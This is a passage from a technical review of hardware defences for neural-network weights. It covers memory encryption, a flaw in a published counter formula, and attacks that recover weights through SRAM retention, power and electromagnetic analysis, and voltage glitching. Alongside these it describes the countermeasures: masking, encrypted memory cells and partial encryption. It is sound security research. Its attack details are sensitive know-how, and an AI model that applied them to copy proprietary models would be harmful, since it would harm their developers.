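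An engine also has to keep up with the memory. The cost estimates assume a memory speed of 22.4 GB/s, at which a new line arrives every 2.9 ns. Every keystream time in the table is longer than that, so the engine must work on several blocks at once. Keeping up requires finishing 1.4 billion blocks per second, which one pipelined engine could do at 1.4 GHz, or two at 700 MHz.

Naskar uses typical figures for AES circuits to project that a single engine would occupy 0.04 square millimetres in a 28-nanometre process and draw 90 milliwatts. Two slower engines would need twice the area. Memory ten times as fast would need roughly ten times the encryption capacity, or 0.4 square millimetres and 0.9 watts. That area would still be tiny on a die like the Orin's, of about 300 square millimetres, but the power might matter in a small battery-powered device.

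Naskar also simulated 100,000 reads in which both delays varied at random. The data had to wait for its keystream in fewer than 0.1% of reads. At most 3.7 KB of keystream was waiting for data, so the design includes a 4 KB buffer. The simulation left out refresh cycles and conflicts between requests for the same part of the DRAM, and no test has yet covered the complete path from DRAM to NPU.

### A flaw in the published counter

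A 64-byte line needs four AES runs with four different counters, but the published formula supplies only one:

counter = nonce ∥ ⌊address ÷ 64⌋

The half-brackets mean rounding down. The nonce fills 96 of the counter's 128 bits and the line number fills the other 32, which leaves no room for a block's position within its line. Read literally, the formula produces only 16 bytes of keystream, which the engine would have to use four times in the same line. Counter mode usually adds 1 to the counter for each further block, but here that would make neighbouring lines share counter values.

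| | Bytes 0–15 | Bytes 16–31 | Bytes 32–47 | Bytes 48–63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 100, published formula | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 |
| Line 101, published formula | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 |
| Line 100, numbered by block | 400 | 401 | 402 | 403 |
| Line 101, numbered by block | 404 | 405 | 406 | 407 |

With the published formula, line 101 repeats three of the four counters in line 100. Across the model, almost every piece of keystream would encrypt four different pieces of the weights, 48 bytes apart. An attacker with a copy of the DRAM could XOR these encrypted pieces to cancel the keystream, and wherever one of the four was all zeros, this would reveal the other three.

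Naskar makes much the same argument against using a fixed counter for every line. The paper then proves that different lines get different counters, but the proof covers only the first block of each line.

Numbering the 16-byte blocks instead of the lines solves the problem:

counter = nonce ∥ ⌊address ÷ 16⌋

Each line now has four numbers of its own, as the lower half of the table shows. The fix doesn't slow anything down, because the estimates already allow for four AES runs per line. That also suggests the flaw is a slip in the formula rather than a problem with the architecture. The one drawback is that 32-bit block numbers cover only 64 GiB of memory, compared with 256 GiB for 32-bit line numbers. Shortening the nonce to 94 bits would restore the 256 GiB range.

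### Weights encrypted before their address is known

Naskar also does not explain how the addresses used for encryption and decryption are supposed to match. The developer encrypts the weights before distributing them, but the engine decrypts them with a keystream that depends on their physical addresses. The operating system normally chooses those addresses when it loads the model, and it may scatter the weights across many separate 4 KB pages. The developer cannot predict the addresses on every customer's device, and a line loaded at the wrong address decrypts to nonsense.

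A device could always load the model into the same region of DRAM. This would suit a product that runs one fixed model, but the device would have to reserve that memory permanently, and avoiding such reservations is one of Tessera's selling points.

Alternatively, the chip could decrypt the weights as they arrive and re-encrypt them for their new addresses, as GuardNN does. Tessera's engine would then also need to encrypt data leaving the chip. For an 8 GB model, reading and rewriting all the weights at 22.4 GB/s would take about 0.7 seconds. Each load would also need a new nonce or key, because the engine might otherwise reuse an old keystream on a different part of the model.

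Numbering blocks by their position in the model file seems better. The position is the same on every device, so the developer could encrypt the weights once and send every device the same file, with a different small key package for each. If the model occupied one continuous stretch of memory, the engine could find each block's position by subtracting the starting address. Scattered pages would require a table, with about two million entries for an 8 GB model, unless the engine could use the NPU's virtual addresses, which can be continuous even when the physical pages are not. If a malicious operating system supplied false positions, the engine would produce nonsense but would not repeat a keystream, since the weights are encrypted only once.

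### Do AMD and Intel fetch whole pages?

Much of the case for Tessera rests on a comparison with the memory encryption in AMD and Intel processors. Naskar maintains that these systems work on whole 4 KB pages, so an accelerator that needs a small tile must fetch and decrypt the entire page. That would mean 32 times the necessary traffic for the 128 bytes of parameters in a batch-normalisation layer, which rescales activations, and 15 times for a 288-byte tile of a depth-wise convolution, a layer type common in small image classifiers. Assuming an average factor of five, Naskar concludes that page-level encryption would limit throughput to 4.5 GB/s, against 22.1 GB/s for Tessera, and use 22 millijoules more energy per run of ResNet-18.

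In *AMD Memory Encryption*, Kaplan, Powell and Woller (2021) describe an AES engine in each memory controller that encrypts data on its way to DRAM and decrypts it on the way back. The operating system sets a bit for each page to mark whether it is encrypted. They mention a small additional delay for each access but no extra traffic. In a white paper from the same year, Intel explains that its hardware uses the physical address when encrypting each cache line, which in effect gives every line its own key.

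Intel calls a later version of its system "page-granular", which may be the source of the confusion. *Runtime Encryption of Memory With Intel® Total Memory Encryption* (Khosravi, 2022) explains that the term means software can choose a different key for each page. The unit of encryption is much smaller than a page. Intel (2026) states that a 64-byte line consists of four separate 16-byte AES blocks, and the optional tamper check also covers one line at a time. The chip can therefore decrypt a single line without the rest of its page.

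On this evidence, the existing systems fetch no more data than Tessera does, and the claimed savings in bandwidth and energy disappear. Even for a system that did fetch whole pages, the calculation would overstate the penalty, because it treats the rest of each page as wasted, when an accelerator streaming through its weights would usually need the neighbouring ones soon afterwards.

Naskar is right, though, that these systems don't keep weights from a compromised operating system. Intel says its basic version does not stop malware in the operating system, and Khosravi says the version with several keys does not stop a malicious operating system. AMD's SEV-SNP, a system for cloud servers, goes further. It gives each virtual machine its own key and hides the machine's memory from the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a server (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*).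 But it trusts the operating system inside the virtual machine, and the customer administering that operating system may want to copy a licensed model. Tessera's real advantage is that it would keep the plaintext from that operating system too.

### Protected memory that grows on demand

TrustZone, which most phones already have, can also hide weights from the operating system. Naskar objects that such systems set aside memory permanently, so reserving 2 GB on an 8 GB phone leaves only 6 GB for everything else. Wang and colleagues had already built a system that avoids this by expanding the protected memory when a model starts and releasing it afterwards.

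The difficulty is the delay before the first word of an answer. An 8-billion-weight model with 8-bit weights needs 8 GB of memory, and TrustZone can protect only a few contiguous regions, so the operating system may first have to move other programs' data. The system must then read the encrypted weights from flash storage and decrypt them. When run one after another, the start-up steps added 11.6 seconds, of which decryption took 0.9 seconds and making room in memory took up to 4.2 seconds.

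A network uses its weights in a fixed order, so Wang and colleagues let the NPU begin computing with the first weights while later ones were still loading. On a board with a Rockchip processor, this shortened the wait for the first word by 76% to 91% compared with a simple TrustZone version. Compared with an unprotected system that also overlapped loading and computing, the wait was 5% to 28% longer on average, depending on the model and task, and text generation was 1% to 5% slower. They measured these figures on a working prototype, so the figures are more reliable than Tessera's projections. Tessera has no advantage in memory use while a model is running, because its encrypted weights occupy just as much DRAM.

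However, this system stores the weights in DRAM as plaintext. TrustZone controls access to memory but does not encrypt it, and Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on memory from their threat model. An interposer or a cold boot attack could still recover the weights, and Tessera is designed to prevent both. Combining TrustZone with memory encryption might provide the same protection on existing hardware. NVIDIA says that the Orin and Thor boards encrypt the memory regions that TrustZone protects.

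### Weight decryption in a commercial chip

At least one commercial NPU already decrypts weights as it loads them. Neural-ART is the accelerator in STMicroelectronics' STM32N6, a microcontroller (a small, low-power processor) for embedded devices. According to STMicroelectronics' *ST Neural-ART NPU*, a guide for developers, the weights remain encrypted in external memory. Ten stream engines, which move data in and out of the NPU, decrypt the weights as they fetch them. This adds three or four clock cycles of latency, not much more than the one or two allowed for the XOR in Tessera. A working product is good evidence that decryption at the NPU's edge can add little latency, though a microcontroller needs much less memory bandwidth than a phone.

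Neural-ART's encryption, like Tessera's, depends on the data's final address, so moving the encrypted weights makes them unreadable. This is not a problem here because the weights usually stay in flash memory, at an address the developer fixes when building the product. A tool sends the weights to the chip in pieces, each with its final address, and the chip's hardware encrypts them before they are installed.

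The encryption covers weights and other stored parameters. Activations stay unencrypted because the software does not support encrypting them during inference, although the hardware can encrypt data that it writes. The instructions that guide the NPU from one step to the next are also unencrypted and could reveal a good deal about the network's architecture. STMicroelectronics recommends leaving some configuration parameters unencrypted too, because decrypting them can slow inference considerably.

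Some layers may run on the microcontroller's main processor instead of the NPU. That processor can't decrypt weights, so the compiler adds steps in which the NPU decrypts them and puts the plaintext in memory that the processor can read. These layers must be exceptions to STMicroelectronics's statement that decrypted data never leaves the NPU. Software on the main processor could read their weights, and so could a bus probe if the memory is off the chip. A developer can avoid this exposure by choosing a network that runs entirely on the NPU.

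The keys are 128 bits long. The NPU has two bus interfaces, each with room for two keys, and the application must load the keys before the first step of an inference. Both interfaces need the same key because each serves half the stream engines. The current software uses only the first key slot and fixes all the other encryption settings. The guide publishes these settings, even though it advises developers to keep them as secret as possible.

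The guide does not name the cipher, but it says that encrypting data twice with the same settings restores the original, as an XOR keystream would. If the cipher works that way, a developer who installs new weights at the same address should change the key so that the same keystream doesn't encrypt two sets of weights.

The developer has to create, store and deliver the keys, which the STMicroelectronics guide treats as out of scope. The tools come with a default key for testing, and the guide prints it in full, so a product that kept it would have almost no protection. Using one secret key for a whole product line would be safer, but a single leak would then expose the model on every unit sold. Tessera's key package limits that risk only if the developer also encrypts the weights under a different AES key for each device. If all devices share one encrypted file, they also share its key,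 and anyone who extracts that key from one device can decrypt the file.

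## Protecting weights inside the chip

When an accelerator decrypts weights as they enter it, a plaintext copy sits in the on-chip buffer and passes through the arithmetic units. Access rules such as Tessera's keep other software from accessing that copy, but someone with physical access to the device can reach it in other ways.

### Reading the on-chip memory

An ordinary cold boot attack fails against on-chip SRAM, which loses its contents within milliseconds of a power cut. In *SRAM Has No Chill*, Mahmod and Hicks (2022) cooled the processor of a Raspberry Pi 4 before cutting the power, but about half the bits they read back were wrong, no better than chance.

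They then found a method that needs no cooling. Modern chips supply their memory and logic through separate power pins, so that the chip can power down one while the other runs. If an attacker keeps the memory powered from outside while the rest of the chip shuts down, the SRAM keeps its contents. The attacker then restarts the chip with different software and reads the SRAM contents without opening the package.

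Mahmod and Hicks tested three chips with Arm processors. On two of them, they recovered the contents of the first-level caches and a set of large registers without error when the chips were running a simple program. Under Linux, they recovered all of a 4 KB block of data but only 86% to 92% of a block as large as the cache, because the operating system had already replaced some of it. They recovered nothing from the second-level caches, which those two chips overwrite at startup. On the third chip, they read about 95% of a 128 KB internal memory.

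All three were general-purpose processors, and nobody appears to have repeated the attack on a neural network accelerator. An accelerator's buffer also holds only a small part of a large model at a time, so copying an 8 GB model through a 4 MB buffer would take at least 2,000 readings, each at a different point in the inference. A model that fits on the chip might take just one. The encryption key is a better target for a large model, because it also has to be stored on the chip and anyone who has it can decrypt a copy of the DRAM.

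Erasing the SRAM at start-up blocks the attack, but Mahmod and Hicks found few chips that do this in hardware. Letting the chip boot only signed software also blocks it, as does TrustZone, which erases protected memory before releasing it to ordinary programs. Erasing the SRAM at shutdown does not help, because the attacker cuts the power before it can start.

Even erased SRAM can keep a faint record of what it held. Each cell consists of two mirrored circuits, and tiny differences between them determine whether the cell starts as a 0 or a 1 when the power comes on. Holding one value for a long time wears one side more than the other, so the cell becomes more likely to start with the opposite value. In normal use, a readable imprint takes decades to form. Mahmod and Hicks, in *UnTrustZone*, used heat and raised voltage to produce one in less than a day.

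They tested 13 devices from eight manufacturers, again microcontrollers and general-purpose processors. They recovered an AES key with 97.2% accuracy and firmware with up to 95.8% accuracy from two microcontrollers protected by TrustZone. Accuracy was 79% and 93% for the caches of two larger processors. *Beware of Discarding Used SRAMs* (2022) describes recovering the imprint of an image from stand-alone memory chips after four hours of accelerated ageing.

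These error rates matter less for a key than for weights. A 128-bit key read with 97.2% accuracy has about four wrong bits, and there are only 11 million ways to choose up to four bits out of 128, which a computer can check quickly. An attacker can't correct a stolen network's weights this way, and errors in them can badly damage the copy's accuracy, as in Won and colleagues' experiments. An accelerator also overwrites its buffer constantly, so unless the attacker can pause it, imprinting mainly threatens values that stay in one place, such as keys and small models that never leave the chip. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026), a study of smart-home devices, still counts both retention and imprinting among the threats to unattended equipment.

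In microprobing, a more direct attack, the attacker opens the package and taps memory cells or internal wires to read their values. Lee and colleagues consider it most harmful to accelerators with non-volatile memory, which keeps the weights while the power is off and the attacker removes the packaging. They give no example of anyone using it to copy a network from an accelerator.

### Recovering weights from power use and emissions

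Correlation analysis tests guesses about a secret against a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. The attacker records either signal while the chip processes many known inputs, predicts the recordings for each possible weight, and picks the weight whose predictions best match the actual recordings.

Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by the inputs 1, 3 and 5, and its emissions rise with the number of 1s in each product's binary form. An attacker measures signals of 2.1, 3.9 and 3.0 and uses them to compare two guesses for the weight.

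| Input | Measured signal | Result if the weight is 3 | Number of 1s | Result if the weight is 5 | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 3 (00011) | 2 | 5 (00101) | 2 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 9 (01001) | 2 | 15 (01111) | 4 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 15 (01111) | 4 | 25 (11001) | 3 |

The predictions for a weight of 5 rise and fall with the signal, giving a correlation of 1, while those for a weight of 3 have a correlation of 0. Real recordings are so noisy that it takes a great many of them for the right guess to stand out even slightly.

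A neural network adds up thousands of such products, but the chip cannot add them all at once. It builds up a partial sum:

*s*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ₋₁ + *w*ⱼ × *x*ⱼ

Here *x*ⱼ is an input, *w*ⱼ its weight and *s*ⱼ the sum so far. An attacker who has found the first weight can calculate the first sum and use it to test guesses for the second weight, and so on, guessing the weights one at a time instead of all together.

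Parallel arithmetic makes weights harder to recover this way because a probe picks up every active unit at once. If 100 units contribute equally and independently to the signal, the correlation for the right guess falls to a tenth of what it would be with one unit. Telling it apart from chance then takes roughly 100 times as many recordings. Lee and colleagues describe an early proof of concept on a simple array of arithmetic units, and an attempt on a commercial edge accelerator that did not fully succeed even with very basic networks. Other researchers had recovered weights from microcontrollers and FPGAs, most of which ran at lower clock speeds than a GPU.

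### What BarraCUDA recovered

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) recovered weights from a GPU in this way, and they believe they were the first to do so. They attacked two small NVIDIA edge computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, running the image classifier EfficientNet-B0 with random weights. They assume an attacker who knows the network's architecture and can open the device to place a probe near the chip. The attacker also has a second device of the same model, which they use to learn when each weight affects the signal.

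A GPU does not run its threads (parallel strands of a program) on a fixed schedule, so the same calculation appears at a slightly different time in each recording. Horvath and colleagues had to line up millions of recordings before comparing them. They also had to study NVIDIA's compiled software to work out the order in which it adds up the products.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
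| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Layers attacked successfully | First two | First |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Most recordings needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect recordings | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align them | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The shorter 8-bit weights were easier to recover in the first layer but harder in later layers. The Orin's GPU multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the results in a single instruction, so an attacker usually has to guess four weights together. That raises the number of possibilities from 256 to 4.3 billion. In the first layer, weights could be guessed one at a time because the images had only one colour channel, which left a single weight in each partial sum. Horvath and colleagues also isolated weights in a separate one-layer network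 by choosing inputs that set the other three products to zero, but they have not shown that this works deep inside a larger network.

Processing more images at once gave little protection. With 16 images instead of one, the first layer used 14 times as many threads, but the number of recordings needed rose only from about 300,000 to 500,000. A small GPU can run only a limited number of threads at once. The rest wait, which lengthens the recording without adding much noise to any one moment.

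The attack fell well short of copying the whole network. EfficientNet-B0 has millions of parameters, and extracting one million at six minutes each would take 11 years of computing. The work divides easily, so 1,000 machines could do it in about four days. Horvath and colleagues considered full extraction beyond their own resources but within reach of a well-funded company or government. At the same rate, a language model with 8 billion weights would take about 90,000 years of computing, or 90 years on 1,000 machines. Lee and colleagues' view that full recovery is hard in practice therefore still holds for large models but looks less certain for small ones.

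Nobody has shown the attack on a data-centre GPU. Horvath and colleagues expect it to be possible but more expensive, since the attacker might need a separate probe for each of the GPU's many processing blocks. NVIDIA acknowledged their findings and advised users to prevent physical access. That advice is of little use to a developer who wants to keep a model secret from the device's owner.

Power measurements can also expose users' data. Lee and colleagues describe attacks that recovered the outlines of simple images, including medical ones on plain backgrounds, from the power used by a network's first layer.

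### Glitches in the clock and power supply

A digital circuit must finish each step before the next tick of its clock. If an attacker makes a tick come early, or slows the circuit by briefly lowering the supply voltage, the chip may store an unfinished result. Lee and colleagues describe an attack on an FPGA-based accelerator in which disturbing 0.1% of clock cycles significantly reduced the network's accuracy. The attacker did not need to know anything about the network.

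The attacker may be able to work remotely. When several customers share an FPGA in the cloud, one of them can load a circuit that disturbs the power supply of another's accelerator. *PHANTOM* (Bommana, Bishnoi and colleagues, 2026) presents a related attack on shared accelerators that compute inside their memory, along with a countermeasure.

Faults can reveal weights as well as corrupt the network's output. An attacker who knows the architecture can compare the output with and without a fault and work out parameters from the difference.

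A glitch during start-up may be more dangerous than one during inference. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) demonstrated a start-up glitch on NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a chip for cars and other autonomous machines. With cheap equipment, the researchers ran their own code in the secure part of the processor that starts the chip and extracted key material that decrypts later stages of the start-up software. They concluded that firmware updates could not easily prevent the attack. The fault hit the boot processor and not the GPU, but many protections for weights, including Tessera, depend on the chip starting only approved software. The same requirement is among the best defences against reading retained SRAM.

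Lee and colleagues describe a chip that detects glitches by repeatedly encrypting and decrypting a known value with a small cipher. A single error in a cipher scrambles the result, so a glitch that affects the whole chip is very likely to be detected. The detector increased area by 5.9% and caught all 3 million clock glitches and all 100,000 electromagnetic pulses in the tests. It would miss a precisely aimed pulse that disturbed the arithmetic units but not the cipher.

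Detectors can also react too late. *Chypnosis* (2025) showed on AMD FPGAs that a very rapid voltage drop can stop the chip's internal clocks before conventional sensors trigger an erasure. An attacker with specialised laboratory equipment can then read the secrets still stored in the frozen circuit.

### Splitting values into random shares

Masking is the main defence against power and electromagnetic analysis. The chip splits each secret value into two or more random shares and computes on them separately, so no single share reveals anything about the value. In arithmetic masking, the shares add up to the value modulo a fixed number.

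Take a weight of 3, an input of 5 and the fixed number 256. The chip picks a random first share, say 200, and calculates the second as 59, because 200 + 59 = 259, which leaves a remainder of 3. It then multiplies each share by the input:

200 × 5 = 1,000, remainder 232

59 × 5 = 295, remainder 39

Adding the results gives 271, which leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 256, the correct product of 3 and 5. For the next inference, the chip might pick 17 and 242, which also represent 3. Because the numbers inside the multipliers change at random each time, an attacker's predictions for a weight of 3 no longer match the measurements of either share. The attacker would have to combine the signals from both shares to learn anything.

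Addition and multiplication by an unmasked number are easy because the chip can treat each share separately. The ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, is harder because neither share reveals the sign of the real value. For this step, many designs switch to Boolean masking, in which the shares combine by XOR, and then switch back. Each conversion needs extra circuitry and must not expose the value. Masked chips also need a constant supply of random bits.

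Masking can greatly increase a chip's energy use and area. Lee and colleagues report that one form of Boolean masking with three shares multiplied an accelerator's energy use by 37.9. Maji, one of the survey's co-authors, led the design of a chip that reduced this to 5.5 times the energy, with 64% more area. Much of the reduction came from restricting the weights to powers of two, which lets the chip shift bits instead of multiplying. This barely affected accuracy on small medical tasks, such as detecting an irregular heartbeat, but it is not clear how well it would suit a large language model. Several other masked designs need at least about twice the area and power, and most handle only small networks on FPGAs.

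The chip can also keep the values as they are and randomise the order of the multiplications and the units that perform them. An attacker then doesn't know which weight each part of the recording corresponds to. Horvath and colleagues suggest this as a defence against their attack, along with shielding and added noise, but they did not test any of the three.

### Encrypting the memory cells themselves

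A chip can also keep weights encrypted in its own memory until it reads them. An SRAM cell stores each bit together with its opposite. With a second selection wire, a key bit can control which of the two is read, so reading the cell also decrypts it by XOR. An attacker who preserves the cell's contents, ages the cell or probes it gets only ciphertext. The cell does not protect the plaintext that leaves it, so power analysis of the arithmetic units still works.

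Ovy, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Situ Encryption of Single-Transistor Nonvolatile Memories without Density Loss*, achieved the same result with one transistor per bit. They used a ferroelectric transistor, which stays in one of two states without power. During a read, it conducts in one state and stays off in the other. Earlier encrypted memories of this type needed two transistors per bit and sometimes two read cycles.

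The chip applies the key through the voltages at the transistor's two ends. It first sets the output line at one end to the opposite of the key bit and the wire at the other end to the key bit. If the transistor conducts, the output line changes to match the key bit. Otherwise, the output line keeps its starting value.

| Stored bit | Key bit | Output line starts at | Transistor | Output line ends at |
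|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Conducts | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Conducts | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Stays off | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Stays off | 0 |

The last column is the XOR of the first two, which is the decrypted bit. Ovy and colleagues tested this on a manufactured array of 8 by 6 transistors and decrypted every bit correctly. They estimated performance by analyzing a larger array of 128 by 128 bits, which would have 45 times the throughput of AES for encryption and 14 times for decryption. On neural network benchmarks, they estimated that it would reduce latency by 95% compared with AES and by half compared with earlier ferroelectric designs.

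The comparison with AES is generous to this memory, because AES expands a short key into as much keystream as the chip needs, while the memory only applies key bits it already has. Giving every cell its own key bit would require as many secret bits as weight bits. Ovy and colleagues suggest deriving keys from random variations in the transistors and using one key per block to reduce the number of key bits. If a block is longer than its key, or if new weights replace old ones under the same key, the keystream repeats, with the same consequences as in counter-mode encryption.

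### Chips that compute inside their memory

Some accelerators avoid moving weights by doing the arithmetic where the weights are stored. One type stores each weight as the conductance of a cell in a grid of resistive memory (RRAM or ReRAM). The chip applies the inputs as voltages. The current through each cell is the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and the currents add up on a shared wire. Digital versions put small logic circuits among SRAM cells.

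Ordinary encryption does not fit this design because the chip never reads the weights out, leaving no step at which to decrypt them. But the weights stay in a regular grid for long periods, which helps an attacker with a probe, and resistive memory keeps them when the power is off. *Securing Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* notes that recent power analysis attacks can also extract weights from the digital SRAM type, and proposes two countermeasures.

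For very simple weights, the chip can compute on encrypted values directly. Suppose every weight *w* is either +1 or −1, and so is every key value *k*. The memory stores *w* × *k*, and the chip multiplies the matching input *x* by *k* before applying it:

(*w* × *k*) × (*x* × *k*) = *w* × *x*

The key cancels because *k* × *k* is always 1, and the plaintext weight never appears. According to Lee and colleagues, the main overhead is generating a key as large as the model. Some designs reduce this overhead by flipping whole rows or columns together, which is less secure.

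*A Secure Digital In-Memory Compute (IMC) Macro* (Ashok, Maji et al., 2024) presents the first in-memory computing block protected against both side channels and bus probing. The block splits each bit into three shares that give the original bit when combined by XOR, so a 0 might become 1, 1 and 0. Generating fresh random bits for millions of simultaneous operations would be impractical, so the MIT-led team chose logic gates that keep the shares random without fresh bits. For instance, the block multiplies with XNOR gates (the inverse of XOR) because they can process the shares separately. The weights arrive from off-chip memory encrypted with a lightweight cipher, and the chip derives the key from manufacturing variations in its own memory cells.

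The team then attacked their own chip. MIT News' *This tiny chip can safeguard user data while enabling efficient computing* reports that they learned nothing from millions of measurements, while about 5,000 were enough to extract information from an unprotected chip. Because the tests used a physical chip, they are stronger evidence than most in this field, although independent attackers might try other methods.

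MIT News describes the device as slightly more expensive and less energy-efficient. Ashok's 2024 slides, *Secure Digital In-Memory Compute for Machine Learning Applications*, suggest a much larger penalty for the computing block. With 4-bit weights and 1-bit activations, protection reduced the block's performance from 3.01 to 0.49 trillion operations per second per square millimetre, a factor of six. With 8-bit activations, performance fell from 0.67 to 0.061, a factor of eleven. The effect on a whole device would be smaller because the block is only one part of it.

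OmniGuard, a 2026 design from Peking University for resistive memory, reportedly has far lower overhead. It adds 5% to energy use and 3% to area, according to RRAM-Info's *Peking University researchers develop OmniGuard, a two-level security framework*. It encrypts off-chip data with AES, using the resistive memory to run the cipher. Inside the chip, it rearranges the stored bits in a secret order, and a Benes network lets the accelerator compute on them anyway. A Benes network is a set of two-way switches that can put its inputs in any order. For 128 bits, it needs 13 stages of 64 switches, or 832 in all.

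RRAM-Info also reports speedups of 1.33 to 4.38 times and power savings of 1.26 to 2.65 times, but it does not specify which designs are being compared or whether OmniGuard exists as a working chip. Rearranging bits also protects weights less well than MIT's shares. It is meant to stop someone who reads the memory array, and the article mentions no test against power analysis.

Other designs are meant to make a stolen copy useless rather than unreadable. *Guarder* trains a network together with its resistive-memory hardware so that it works normally on authorised chips but performs no better than random guessing on others.

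### Hardware trojans and the limits of the threat model

Like memory encryption, all these defences rely on the manufacturer having built the chip as designed. A hardware trojan could, for example, change activations before the chip computes their authentication tag. Lee and colleagues describe trojans triggered by a rare input, a particular sequence of inputs or repeated access to the same memory address.

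No known method catches every type of trojan. Inspectors can look for a trojan's extra power use, but they usually need a chip known to be clean for comparison. An accelerator can also include a spare arithmetic unit that repeats each of the other units' work in turn and checks for differences. A stronger method requires the chip to prove mathematically that it multiplied its matrices correctly. A false result then has a negligible chance of passing, but the proof does not reveal a trojan that leaks the weights without changing any results.

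Papers on memory encryption generally leave attacks on the chip itself out of scope. One reason is the traditional view that attacking a chip's internal memory takes expensive equipment and rare skills, though Mahmod and Hicks showed that this is not always true. Another reason is that masking multiplies a chip's energy use, whereas Hua and colleagues expected their AES engines to add very little.

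Attacks that measure a chip's emissions are also hard to study, because most memory encryption designs exist only in simulation and a simulated chip has no emissions. Researchers can argue from the strength of AES that an attacker on the bus learns nothing about the data, but they can't test what a chip leaks until somebody builds it. Leaving these attacks out of the threat model is reasonable for a large model on a server in a guarded building, but much harder to justify for a camera on a public street, especially if its model is small enough to fit on the chip.

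## Cheaper ciphers, partial encryption and weight shuffling

Designers may call a protection "lightweight" because it encrypts every weight with a smaller cipher than AES, applies AES to only some of the weights, or shuffles the weights into a secret order instead of encrypting them. A smaller cipher can still hide every value, but partial encryption and shuffling leave real weight values exposed, so their security depends on what an attacker can do with those values.

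### A smaller cipher for every weight

Trivium is a stream cipher, which produces a keystream directly instead of scrambling fixed-size blocks. It holds 288 bits in three shift registers, which are rows of storage cells whose contents move along one place at each step. In each step, a few logic gates combine some of the cells to make one bit of keystream and the new bits that enter the registers. The chip loads an 80-bit key and an 80-bit starting value, runs 1,152 steps without using the output, and then XORs the keystream with the data. AES takes much more circuitry because it puts every 16-byte block through at least ten rounds of substitution and mixing.

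Nacc-Guard, an accelerator design from 2023, places a Trivium engine on the memory bus. Its designers added the engine to two open-source accelerators and found that it needed about a third of the extra hardware that AES did. In simulation, three image classifiers ran on average 3.63 times as fast with Trivium as with AES.

The speed comparison probably overstates Trivium's advantage, because the AES version used direct encryption instead of counter mode. The area saving is also smaller than the differences among AES engines. The engines that Zuo and colleagues list take 0.17 to 0.39 square millimetres per GB/s, while GuardNN's take about 0.03, although they come from different generations of chip manufacturing.

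Trivium suits weights better than ordinary program data. It generates its keystream in sequence, so a jump to an unrelated address requires a new starting value and another 1,152 set-up steps. Trivium's structure lets an engine compute 64 steps per clock cycle, so set-up takes 18 cycles. That is more than twice the 8 cycles needed to generate keystream for a 64-byte cache line, but it adds only 3.5% to the time for a 4 KB tile of weights.

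The security is weaker than with AES. Guessing an 80-bit key is still far beyond an ordinary attacker, but it takes 2⁴⁸ times less work than guessing a 128-bit one. The starting value, like a version number, must change whenever the chip writes new data. Nacc-Guard encrypts only transfers whose address is a multiple of eight, so whether it encrypts every weight depends on how the bus aligns the data. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* keeps AES for all off-chip data and reduces the hardware it needs, which seems the safer way to save area.

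### Encrypting the largest weights

SEAL, a design by Zuo and colleagues, gained most of its speed by leaving about half the weights unencrypted. In the convolutional layers of an image classifier, it groups the weights by the input channel they multiply, such as the red part of a photograph. It then adds up the absolute values in each group and encrypts the groups with the largest totals. A group containing 0.6 and −0.5 scores 1.1, and a group containing 0.1 and −0.2 scores 0.3, so SEAL would encrypt the first group. The idea comes from pruning, where networks can recover their accuracy after losing the groups with the smallest totals.

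Some activations need encryption too, because an attacker who can read everything that enters and leaves a layer can solve for its weights. SEAL therefore encrypts each input channel multiplied by encrypted weights, and it fully encrypts a few layers near the beginning and end of the network. An attacker can then calculate only the product of a hidden input and hidden weights. Zuo and colleagues treat this as secure, but an attacker could collect products of the same weights with many different inputs. The paper does not analyse what those products reveal together.

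To decide how much to encrypt, the researchers tried to copy three classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their simulated attacker had 5,000 images, generated 40,000 more from them and labelled these with the protected network's outputs. The attacker kept the unencrypted weights fixed and trained replacements for the encrypted ones, starting from random values.

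| Share of weights encrypted | Average accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 40% or more | About 75% |
| All | 75% |

Zuo and colleagues chose 50% because, at that level, doctored images that fooled the copy were also no more likely to fool the original than under full encryption. In 2022, Che and Wang's *DNNCloak* repeated the retraining test on one of the three networks. With 20% of the weights encrypted, the copy reached more than 85% accuracy. Matching the protection of full encryption required encrypting about 50%. The share of weights that must be encrypted therefore has to be measured for each network.

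Both tests probably understate the risk. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the fixed, unimportant weights may have hindered retraining, but a real attacker could adjust those weights as well. If the developer had fine-tuned a public model (trained it further for a particular task), the attacker could also fill the gaps with the public weights instead of random numbers, which neither paper tests.

### Altering twenty weights per layer

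*Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proposed changing far fewer weights. The method is for chips that compute inside resistive or phase-change memory. Decrypting a weight there means rewriting its memory cell, which takes time and gradually wears the cell out.

The method calculates a gradient for each weight, which measures how quickly the network's error changes as that weight changes. It selects the weights with the largest gradients in each layer and shifts each one by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the error. The key lists the position of each shifted weight and the direction of its shift. During inference, the chip reverses the shifts one layer at a time and reapplies them after using the layer.

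| Network | Weights shifted per layer, at most | Size of shift | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20 | 0.2 | 69.75% | 0.70% |
| ResNet-50 | 30 | 0.1 | 76.13% | 0.44% |
| ResNet-101 | 20 | 0.1 | 77.38% | 0.14% |
| VGG-16 | 30 | 0.2 | 71.59% | 0.82% |

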